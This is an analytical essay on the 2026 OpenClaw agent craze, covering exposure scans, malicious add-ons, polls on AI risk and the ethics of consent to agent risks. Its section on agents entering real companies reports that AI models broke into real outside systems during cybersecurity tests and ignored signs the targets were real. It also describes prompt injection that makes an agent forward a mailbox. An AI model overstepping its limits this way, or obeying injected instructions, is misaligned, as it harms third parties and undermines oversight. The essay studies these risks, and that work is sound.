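The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a free hobby project. After Anthropic objected that the name Clawdbot infringed its trademark, he renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw took off in late January, when a post on the technology site Hacker News drew attention to it (*Agents Unleashed*). Steinberger soon reported two million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers star projects they like. Programmers could already connect an AI model to their own software, but most people lacked the time or skill. According to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026), OpenClaw made this easier because it was fairly simple to install and users could send it instructions through ordinary messaging apps.

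OpenClaw can read and change files, run commands and control a web browser on the computer where it is installed. Users can also connect it to their email, calendar, chat accounts, lights and speakers. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

Companies that scan the internet for copies of the program provide a better sign of use than stars and visitors, which measure interest. OpenClaw's control page can normally be opened only from the computer it runs on, but many users put their agent on a rented server and opened the page to the internet so they could reach it from anywhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of these exposed copies rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, by 31 January. Installation followed publicity closely. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports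 that Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked on 27 January and that exposed copies rose by 177% between that day and the next.

Most of the exposed copies that Censys found still required a token, although Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as one. Some owners never chose to install OpenClaw. Krebs on Security describes an attack in which criminals tampered with an update to a programming assistant called Cline so that it installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines.

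### Moltbook and the malicious add-ons

On 27 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. Schlicht said an agent had written all the code. Within a week, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents but just over 100,000 messages, so most of the agents had apparently never posted. Some of those that did post founded a parody religion called Crustafarianism.

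Some press reports likened all this to the arrival of human-level AI. *Agents Unleashed* instead attributes the posts to the owners' prompts or to the descriptions they had written in their agents' memory files. Moltbook was therefore poor evidence that agents had developed aims of their own. Its security, however, appears to have been careless, since on 2 February the security company Wiz revealed a flaw that had exposed the personal data of thousands of people (VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*).

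Add-ons caused more direct trouble. OpenClaw users can download them from a public catalogue called ClawHub to give their agents new abilities. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security audited 2,857 add-ons and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used a fake installation requirement to trick people into installing a program that steals data from Apple computers. Koi's researchers used their own OpenClaw agent to help with the audit.

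About 12% of the audited add-ons were malicious, but the share of downloads or users affected may differ, because one attacker can upload hundreds of add-ons that hardly anyone installs. Experts' tools also differ in which add-ons they flag as dangerous. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 ClawHub submissions by three scanners. Of the add-ons that any scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged just 0.69%.

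### Who spread enthusiasm and who spread alarm

The early enthusiasm came mostly from users. A reviewer at the technology site MacStories wrote that he "gave in to peer pressure" after repeatedly seeing people he followed mention the agent, and that it then transformed his idea of what a personal assistant could be. Online influencers recommended running OpenClaw on a rented server and often told viewers that it had no guardrails.

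Companies that could profit from OpenClaw soon backed it. By February, Tencent Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and DigitalOcean all offered one-click installation, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). By mid-March, China's biggest cloud providers had all embraced OpenClaw or a product derived from it, and OpenAI had hired Steinberger (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI". This supports the criticism Cantor and colleagues made in their work on opioids, that the amplification framework gives too little weight to economic incentives.

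The alarm came mainly from security specialists. The security firm Snyk warned early on that an agent able to run commands was "one prompt injection away from disaster". Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco called OpenClaw an "absolute nightmare". Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses, warned that an attacker who broke into one computer running OpenClaw could take the keys to many other services. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus told readers who cared about their security or privacy not to use it.

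The warnings had a factual basis that others could check, although security firms also profit from fear. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories (formal notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April, in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. More researchers were looking for flaws and the project was getting better at handling their reports, so the increase does not mean the software was getting worse.

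Many people and institutions spread both messages. Steinberger himself wrote that "most non-techies should not install this". The clearest example is China, where official warnings and official encouragement alternated:

| Date in 2026 | Encouragement | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Cloud companies rent out servers for OpenClaw | The industry ministry's vulnerability database warns of attacks and leaks |
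| Early March | Nearly 1,000 people reportedly queue at Tencent's headquarters to have it installed | |
| 10–12 March | Tencent launches a range of OpenClaw products, and a national computing service offers users free AI processing | The national emergency response team issues an alert, and state bodies face restrictions |
| 17 March | Baidu holds an OpenClaw event | |

The queue in Shenzhen described in The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) formed about a month after the first official warning. That warning evidently did not prevent the craze, though few of the people in the queue may have heard of it. The March alert was harder to miss. According to Liao and Chen's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026), it warned that weak default security settings could let an intruder take full control of the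 system. The same alert noted that all the major domestic cloud platforms offered one-click installation (China Daily, 2026). In the same week, Caixin Global (2026) reported that a national computing service was giving away processing for OpenClaw. People who see such an offer may reasonably doubt that the danger is serious.

### What users themselves saw as a risk

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what Reddit users wrote about OpenClaw. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April, and used an AI model to select first-person accounts and label them. The labels recorded what the writer cared about (such as privacy or cost), which part of the agent was involved, and what happened as a result. The final sample contained 73,093 posts.

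About 72% of these concerned whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do on its own, or what it cost. Roughly a tenth concerned what it could access. Of the 44,767 posts that described an outcome, only 1,026 (2.3%) were mainly about actual or expected harm to the user's data or systems. Almost seven times as many, 6,955, were mainly about the money or computing resources the agent used. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled.

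The users who did write about danger mostly described the access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another wondered whether it could indirectly touch anything outside its assigned folder. A third listed the agent's known flaws, the default setting that left its control page open, and four protections that owners had to add themselves. These users judged the risk much as a security researcher would, by what could go wrong, so not all users judge an agent only by its record.

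However, this finding has a narrow basis, because one researcher read only 20 of the 719 posts in the relevant category to learn how users described risk. Ma and colleagues also counted both harm that people expected and harm that had occurred. The posts therefore show how some users thought about risk, but they cannot show that harm was rare, partly because someone whose passwords have been copied may not know it yet.

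Many users knew what their agents could access and still kept giving them more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for theirs. Others set limits in advance. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not see their files, and another required a person's approval before anything went out. Users were less happy to supervise the agent while it worked. One complained that it kept asking permission for things they had just told it to do, and another found that the approval requests never appeared on a machine without a screen.

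When the agent failed, people rarely gave it up. They typically switched its AI model, moved it to another computer or gave it easier work. But Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, and people who had stopped using OpenClaw had less reason to post about it. The sample also starts after the first warnings, so it has no baseline for measuring their effect.

### Did people act on the warnings?

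CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives the most optimistic answer, arguing that exposure fell by 53% in about six weeks as owners responded to the warnings. It compares a February count of 135,000 by the company SecurityScorecard with a count of 63,070 by Censys on 31 March. Other published counts make this conclusion doubtful. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that researchers had found more than 40,000 exposed copies, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper from August, cites reports of more than 500,000.

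| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies | Who counted or reported them |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 in total | Cruz |
| 9 February | Over 40,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys |
| August | Over 500,000 | *ASTELD* |

The claimed fall appears only when one company's count is compared with another's. Censys's own counts almost tripled between January and March, but they are not directly comparable either, because Censys searched for the agent's two earlier names in January and for "openclaw" in March. The August figure may come from another method again. The counts do not establish that exposure fell after the warnings, and they may show that it rose.

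Even a real fall would not prove that owners had made their agents safer. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own machines. The share with versions open to a known login flaw fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. At most 2.9% of the addresses with old versions had upgraded.

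The same could happen with OpenClaw. If 100,000 copies were exposed in February, 70,000 of their owners lost interest and shut them down, and 33,000 new users exposed theirs, the count would fall to 63,000 without anyone changing a setting. An owner who did close the control page would no longer appear in the scans, but the agent would still have the same access to email and files.

In China, some people removed OpenClaw. By 11 March, sellers were advertising home visits to uninstall it for 299 yuan, about $44 (City News Service, *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades*, 2026). Cao and Jiang reported in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that the search term "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on a large second-hand marketplace. But the one seller whose sales they give had completed just over ten jobs. The customers may also have been disappointed or worried about their bills.

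Enthusiasm continued after the March warnings. About half of the copies that Censys found on 31 March were on the servers of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The official restrictions covered state bodies, so private users could carry on. In early April, *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) described a standing-room-only Saturday night event in a Beijing bar, where people had brought laptops to learn about OpenClaw.

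The evidence of precautions is better for hobbyists. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Apple's small Mac Mini computers sold out as people looked for a separate machine to run the agent on. Some buyers may also have wanted a machine that could stay on all night. A separate computer protects the files on the main one, but not a mailbox the user connects to the agent. The MacStories reviewer, for example, installed the agent on a spare Mac Mini and gave it access to his Gmail.

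Suppliers made some of the clearest changes to settings. The first version named OpenClaw no longer let owners run the control page without a password, token or trusted private network. DigitalOcean, which had offered one-click installation in February, launched a service in August that runs each agent in isolation and checks updates before users receive them (Forkast). Such changes protect people who have never read a warning, if they use the new version. Cruz found that the number of exposed copies under the old name Moltbot, some of which could run without a password, was still growing in early February.

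Zheng and colleagues suggest why warnings alone might have achieved little among people without technical training. These users may not understand a warning, may not know what to do about it, or may not be able to do it. The Chinese vulnerability database tried to address the second problem with specific advice, such as granting minimum permissions and limiting the agent's exposure to the internet (Tom's Hardware). Cruz describes the third problem among people who tried to reach their agent from outside. An error message recommended a secure private connection, but many switched off a protection instead because that was easier.

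### Agents that entered real companies

The second episode concerned the AI companies' own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation, but an error in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

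Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models. CNN ran the headline *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express ran *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In Anthropic's cases, people had left access open by mistake, whereas "breakout" suggests an escape. Even so, the milder description is hardly reassuring, because we would expect a person told that a break-in was only an exercise to stop on finding that the victim was real.

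In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. The warning was therefore mainly about future systems, not the agents people were already using for email.

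On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Leaders of some AI companies were asking for a slowdown in development, but he opposed one, saying it would give China an advantage. His tone had softened by early November, when he said he did not mind guardrails (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The main polls on the episode came out before his November remarks.

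### What the polls can show

Three national polls appeared within three weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, split almost evenly between "very" and "somewhat" concerned. 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of those companies.

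On 8 October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

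These figures show high concern, but they do not show that the events of the autumn raised it. In February, 63% of adults had already given Pew Research Center a similar answer about the speed of AI. The pollsters and the wording differ, so the one-point gap is weak evidence of a change. Concern rose by six points between February and September if Pew's wording drew five points more agreement than AP-NORC's would have, but fell by four if it drew five points less.

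When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% of people wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In total, 77% favoured a pause or a slowdown, compared with AP-NORC's 64% about a week later. The polls asked different questions, but a reader who saw only the headline figures might think opinion had changed sharply in a few days.

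The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked one of the same questions in March and September. In September, 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. This counts against a general rise in pessimism, but people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their expectations about daily life.

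Reports that agents from several companies had broken into real systems did not make autonomous agents the public's main worry either. In a survey taken after those reports, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

It is even harder to tell whether the warnings affected agent use. SEON's survey of weekly agent use came after them, but a single survey cannot show a change. Records from the companies that run the agents would be more useful, especially counts of people who disconnected a mailbox or turned permission prompts back on in the weeks after each disclosure. Meanwhile, Anthropic was making automated review, rather than permission prompts, the default in more of its apps.

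### Where the predictions fit

The amplification framework suggests that concern should rise when an agent does serious harm in a way its maker had ruled out. The test incidents come closest to this, because the companies had believed their tests were isolated from real systems. Quinnipiac's stable figure does not support the prediction, but it does not clearly refute it either, because the question was about daily life and many people may not have regarded a break-in during a test as serious harm.

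Under the framework, concern should also rise when a flaw exposes many people, even if few thefts are known. OpenClaw's open control pages and Moltbook's leaked data were flaws of this kind, and they alarmed security researchers and the Chinese authorities. Among Americans in general, however, Pew's surveys show concern about AI almost unchanged since 2023. Again, this may not contradict the framework, because the prediction assumes that people have heard about the event, and many Americans had probably never heard of OpenClaw.

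Resignations should raise concern most where trust is already low, and 74% of people expressed little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Coxon's departure could therefore be expected to raise concern. But it came within weeks of the test disclosures, and no poll measured the effects of the two separately.

The framework fits the case of Summer Yue's deleted emails better. It predicts that concern will stay low when a user grants broad access against clear advice, because people blame the user. Krebs on Security admitted to "a little schadenfreude" about the case. The incident still got a lot of coverage, so a story can spread widely even when readers blame its subject. Nobody measured whether the coverage made readers more worried about agents.

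Kasperson and colleagues also suggested that people may take official reassurance as a sign that those in charge do not care. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and a science teacher from Utah complained to Ortutay and Sanders that he was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. Both are consistent with that suggestion, but many people disapprove of a president for reasons unrelated to the issue, and the poll cannot show that the "hoax" remark changed anyone's mind.

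OpenClaw's users often responded to failure by trying another model or host, which doesn't fit the prediction that a scandal at one company makes people wary of its rivals. But most of them were complaining about unreliable work, and they might react differently to a theft.

The framework is most convincing as a description of how the message changed from one audience to another. Programmers heard about an agent that fixed code while they slept, corporate security staff heard about stolen keys, and people in Shenzhen heard a government warning and an offer of free computing power. The framework also accounts for effects far removed from any actual loss, such as restrictions on state employees and a small trade in uninstalling the software. But this is weak support, because almost any course of events would have produced some enthusiasm, some alarm and some side effects.

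### Why two cases cannot establish cause

Marcus recalls that an agent called AutoGPT became very popular in some circles for a few weeks in 2023, and that he warned the US Senate that systems like it could have drastic security consequences. By the end of that year it was largely forgotten. Marcus attributes this to AutoGPT's unreliability, which made people lose patience, though the dates alone might suggest that the warnings had worked. Similarly, if OpenClaw's use had collapsed in April, boredom and high bills would have been as plausible an explanation as fear.

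In both episodes, several possible causes arrived together. OpenClaw's users read warnings in the same weeks that they received new versions, better hosting offers and their first large bills. In the autumn, the test disclosures, the resignation and Trump's remarks overlapped with midterm election campaigns in which data centres had become a prominent issue. The two cases also attracted an unusual amount of attention. An agent that spread quietly, or a resignation that no newspaper reported, might have shown what happens without amplification, but neither would have been chosen as an example.

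The evidence about behaviour and the evidence about opinion also come from different groups. The evidence about behaviour comes mainly from server owners, Chinese consumers and people who post on Reddit, while the evidence about opinion comes from American adults, most of whom have probably never installed an agent like OpenClaw. Together they do not show that people grew more worried and kept using agents anyway, because the server owners may never have been worried.

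Cruz's method could have provided a much better test of the alert's effect. He scanned the whole internet for OpenClaw every day with the same probe, but his published series ends on 8 February, a month before the main Chinese alert on 10 March. If the scans had continued, researchers could have compared the number of exposed copies in China and elsewhere before and after the alert. If the number had fallen by 30% in China and 25% elsewhere, only about five percentage points of the Chinese drop could have been attributed to the alert. Even that difference might have had another cause, because the Chinese craze had peaked just before the alert and might have faded faster anyway.

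## Whether users and bystanders have consented to the risk

Many OpenClaw users knew of the dangers and kept using their agents. If they understood and accepted the risk, a security researcher who would have chosen differently has little reason to object on their behalf. But the people who emailed those users did not accept that risk, and many of them probably do not know that an agent reads their messages.

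### What counts as consent

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of consent mainly for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission for someone to do something to you "under a certain description". For example, a patient's consent to an examination does not cover surgery.

For consent to be valid, the person asking for it must disclose the important facts. The person giving it must understand those facts, choose voluntarily, be competent to decide, and authorise the act rather than just put up with it. An encyclopedia article also titled *Informed Consent* gives a longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which adds the recommendation of a plan and a decision in favour of it.

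Philosophers disagree about how much someone must understand to give valid consent. Patients regularly fail to grasp basic facts that their doctors have told them, as Dougherty notes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, so a strict standard would invalidate much of the consent that medicine relies on. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side ought to disclose. But according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, people must at least understand what they are authorising. By that standard, the user of an email agent must know that it can send and delete mail, and arguably that a stranger's message can redirect it, but need not know how a language model works.

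| Condition | Installing an agent | Clicking a permission prompt | Switching on auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | General warnings and a list of permissions | A command, often without its effects | Kinds of action, but no particular ones |
| Understanding | Easy for access to mail, harder for hidden instructions | Requires reading, and sometimes technical skill | Requires a grasp of the worst plausible result |
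| Voluntariness | Clear for hobbyists, doubtful for some employees | Usually clear, though refusing may halt the work | Doubtful if constant prompts make the agent unusable |
| Competence | Seldom in doubt for adults | Seldom in doubt for adults | Seldom in doubt for adults |
| Authorisation | Covers access | Covers one action, if the user read the prompt | Covers a policy of not being asked |

Competence here means the ability to understand and decide, which does not require technical skill. A user who cannot interpret a shell command is still competent, and a better explanation could provide the understanding they lack.

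An employee who has to use an agent to keep their job has consented only in a weak sense. Criminals used a tampered update to install OpenClaw on machines whose owners had not consented at all.

Even a hobbyist who freely installs an agent has not consented to everything it later does. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that people normally consent to something for a particular purpose, with some idea of what will follow, and can change their minds. But someone who connects a mailbox to an agent gives it access for purposes they have not thought of yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that consent to an action normally ends when the action is done, whereas one request to an agent can set off a long series of further actions, some by other agents. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, another agent may continue anyway, and outsiders may already have stored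 the user's data.

*Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what its user asked for. People already make this distinction with house keys. An owner who gives a cleaner a key has agreed to let the cleaner into the house, but not to let the cleaner hold a party there.

### An action, a policy and a reflex

A user who reads an agent's draft reply and clicks "allow" has consented to that reply. A user on auto-approve has agreed not to be asked, but they cannot have consented to the reply in the same way because they never saw it.

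Choosing to auto-approve an agent's actions can be reasonable. Patients sometimes tell a surgeon to do whatever seems best, and few people would call their consent invalid merely because they declined to hear the details. For auto-approve to count as consent, the user should know what range of actions it covers, how badly it could plausibly go, and how to turn it off. The company can also tell users that nobody knows the exact probability of serious harm.

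Regret does not invalidate consent. One student wished they had seen OpenClaw's email to a professor before it went out, but they had still authorised it.

Consent to a policy can also go out of date. A new model, tool or attack can change the risks that come with the same permission. *Anumati* (2026) describes a login system that blocked each user's session until they had accepted the latest version of its terms. An agent's maker could similarly ask for fresh consent whenever the agent gains new powers, although many users would presumably click through that request too.

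If a hidden instruction makes an agent on auto-approve forward a user's mailbox, the user has not consented to the theft, any more than a taxi passenger consents to a hijacking. A user who knew about prompt injection may still have consented to the *risk* of theft. A company could fairly point to that consent when the user asks why it allowed the setting, but the thief could not use it to justify the theft.

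Approving out of habit usually amounts to neither kind of consent, because the person cannot say what they approved. Bioethicists discuss the similar case of a patient who signs a form without reading it. The signature may express trust in the doctor, but the patient lacks the information needed to authorise that particular procedure.

Some users who approve prompts by reflex may have decided that reading them is a waste of time, and so have in effect chosen not to be asked. But each prompt covers only one command, and a user who wants a general policy can usually choose one in the settings. Researchers could find out which users meant to accept a general policy by stopping people just after they click and asking what they approved, and whether the agent could do anything similar in future without asking. Someone who cannot answer the first question and says no to the second has consented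 to neither the action nor a policy.

The company may answer that the user had a fair chance to read before approving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar view, that what matters in many areas of life is the opportunity to choose well rather than the quality of the choice. But it also argues that a doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. Anthropic is in that doctor's position because it attributes many of its users' approvals to reflex, so it can't treat their clicks as proof that they understood.

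Whether a company may replace the permission prompt with an automated check depends on why consent matters. One reason is that it protects people, and the check does this better, since it stopped far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than people did. Another is autonomy, people's right to run their own affairs. On that view, even if the check is better, the company must still ask, just as a surgeon with good judgment may not operate on someone who has refused.

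The better reason for an agent to ask before deleting a database seems to be protection, because hardly anyone wants to lose one by accident. Autonomy matters more when the agent is about to send an email in the user's name. An automated check may be able to tell that accepting an invitation is harmless, but only the user knows whether they want to go.

### People who never chose the agent

Most discussion of permissions leaves out bystanders like Bob. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes starting with three roles: those who bear a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold more than one role, and the user of an email agent holds all three. The company that sells the agent benefits and decides, but bears little of the risk to any one mailbox. Bob bears a risk, had no part in the decision and may gain nothing.

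Colleagues on a shared system can also bear risks they didn't consent to. If one programmer's agent deletes a file that another team needs, that team loses work because of access it never approved. It may still benefit if agents make the whole company faster.

Some bystanders have already refused consent by using a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors to stay out of their websites. Of 30 agents in a 2025 index cited by *Anumati*, only six had an explicit statement that their web crawlers respect such files, and 16 had no clear statement on the subject. An agent without a clear statement may still respect the file, but the website owner can't tell whether the refusal had any effect.

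The widest group is the public, which would suffer from a large-scale failure whether or not it uses agents. Asking everyone's permission is impossible. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that requiring unanimous consent would create "a society of stalemates", in which any resident could stop everyone else from driving in their town.

Philosophers have instead asked what people *would* accept if they did not know their own place in society. The answer depends on how cautious these people are assumed to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains that John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected benefit. If a technology had a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, Rawls's rule might forbid it even where Harsanyi's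 would allow it.

### Imposing a risk without permission

In "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she was permitted to turn on the stove, but ought not to have caused the death. Some philosophers reply that the two claims cannot both be true, and would give up the one about the death.

On Thomson's view, a user might be permitted to connect a well-tested agent to a mailbox even if an unknown flaw later exposes Bob's letter, though that exposure ought not to have happened. Conversely, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire, so a year without a leak does not show that the user was entitled to take the risk.

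In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) builds on Thomson's theory of rights to argue that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that others may infringe it if the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk. He measures that burden as the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of 100 units of harm is as heavy a burden as a 10% chance of 10 units. If the harm occurs, the person who imposed the risk may owe compensation.

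This account can make rights look very weak. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that making toast creates a minute risk of burning down a neighbour's home. A wish for toast could then be enough to outweigh the neighbour's right against that risk.

An obvious repair, limiting the right to risks above some threshold, would let someone avoid infringing anyone's rights by spreading the danger across many people. Smith discusses McCarthy's example of a man who dumps a toxic chemical into a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person is harmed.

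Many people can also each impose a small risk on Bob. Suppose each email agent has a 0.01% chance per year of leaking its user's mailbox, and 100 people who keep Bob's letters use one. If the leaks are independent, Bob faces about a 1% chance each year that his letters will be exposed. A threshold of, say, 0.1% per user would allow all 100 to run their agents, even though Bob's total risk is ten times that. If they all use the same company's agent, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to the total risk the company imposes on him.

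### The email example, for the user and for Bob

Suppose Bob writes to a friend about a medical diagnosis. The friend's agent can read, sort and send mail without asking for approval each time, which saves the friend half an hour a day. The friend knows what the agent can do, has read about prompt injection and could turn the agent off, and so has validly consented to the risk to their own affairs. If the friend had never heard of prompt injection, they would have consented to the ordinary risk of mistakes but hardly to the risk of an attack.

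Nothing the friend clicks can give consent for Bob. Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, and then looks for a rule about exceptions. He considers five candidates, which give different answers in Bob's case:

| When exposing Bob is acceptable | What this means for the friend |
|---|---|
| The total benefit outweighs the risk | The friend may use the agent, because half an hour a day outweighs a small risk to Bob |
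| Bob's own benefit outweighs his risk | The friend may not, unless quicker replies are worth it to Bob |
| As above, or Bob gains from a system in which several people bear the same risk | The friend may, if Bob also uses an agent and gains enough from it |
| The risk belongs to a social system that works to Bob's advantage | The friend may, even if Bob gains only elsewhere, for instance from a clinic whose agent answers him sooner |
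| The same, and the system is equitable | The friend may only if Bob also gets a fair share of the benefits |

Hansson rejects simply comparing total benefits with total risks because that lets one person's gain offset another's exposure. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since it would also stop most traffic. He settles on the equitable system as a preliminary proposal and admits that it needs more detail.

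By that rule, the friend can probably let the agent read Bob's plans for the weekend. Letting it read his diagnosis is harder to justify. Bob may benefit very little from other people's agents, and the friend could spend a few minutes keeping medical messages away from the agent. The harm is also difficult to repair, because a stranger who learns the diagnosis can't be made to forget it, whereas a bank can refund a forged invoice. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair.

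Telling Bob about the agent would be an improvement. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that clinics should tell patients in plain language when an agent has analysed their data, even if they already suspect it, and should also tell them that they can ask for a human review. The friend could add a similar note to every email, although Bob's first message would have gone through the agent before he saw the note. Even after being told, Bob would not have consented if email were his only way to reach the person, as it might be for a tenant whose landlord answers only email.

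### Whose judgment should guide policy

Since nobody can ask every bystander, governments have to decide which risks to allow. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that psychological and social mechanisms inflate the public's estimates of risk. He proposed giving authority to expert agencies that would be insulated from politics and weigh costs against benefits.

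Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their vision of a good society. They call this cultural cognition, and argue that it explains disagreements among experts as well as laypeople. If they are right, an expert agency removes some factual errors from the law, but also the values that the public's fears express. They concede that this may be the best argument for Sunstein's plan, because excluding those values would spare the law bitter fights over whose vision of society should win.

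Sunstein answered that cultural cognition largely results from people's limited powers of reasoning, and so deserves no more respect than other biases. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions this way.

Separating the facts from the choice of what risk to accept makes much of this dispute easier. Security researchers can test whether hidden text can make a particular agent forward a mailbox. But they have no special authority to decide how many saved hours would justify a one in 10,000 chance of that happening, because that is not a technical question.

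A preference that looks like a miscalculation may express a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so the second is better if only expected deaths count. Someone who understands these numbers may still choose the first to avoid the larger disaster. The Australians who want AI to be as safe as flying could likewise be expressing a value rather than misjudging the numbers.

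Sunstein was worried about a public more frightened than the experts. With OpenClaw, security researchers are more alarmed than users, so deferring to experts would mean stricter rules than users want. Sunstein's reasoning still supports deferring to them, because a run of sessions without incident can easily mislead a user about the size of a rare risk. The reply from Kahan and colleagues would now support the enthusiasts, whose willingness to take the risk may reflect how much they value independence and free time. But it can't justify a false belief that agents always recognise hidden instructions.

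An AI company might respond to a worried public by citing its developers' expertise, then respond to worried security researchers by citing its customers' freedom of choice. Either argument might be sound, but a company that uses both should explain why expertise counts in one case and not in the other.

Deferring to experts gives no clear direction on AI in general, because AI developers are mostly optimistic while specialists in AI risk expect serious harm. An expert panel's conclusion therefore depends largely on who is chosen for it. Hansson adds that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. This is a reason not to rely completely on expert reassurance. The alarmed experts may also have overestimated the danger, but waiting for proof would be a poor policy if the possible harm were irreversible.

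### The objection from paternalism

Rules that stop adults from running an agent as they like may seem paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." A user knows better than any security researcher how much their time is worth and how much they would mind losing their mail.

Paternalism is a good objection to a ban on experiments with a spare computer and an empty mailbox. It is much weaker once the mailbox contains the diagnosis of the user's friend Bob, because a rule that protects Bob from the user's agent does not override Bob's choices. Mill's principle gives people sovereignty over themselves, but not over the people they correspond with.

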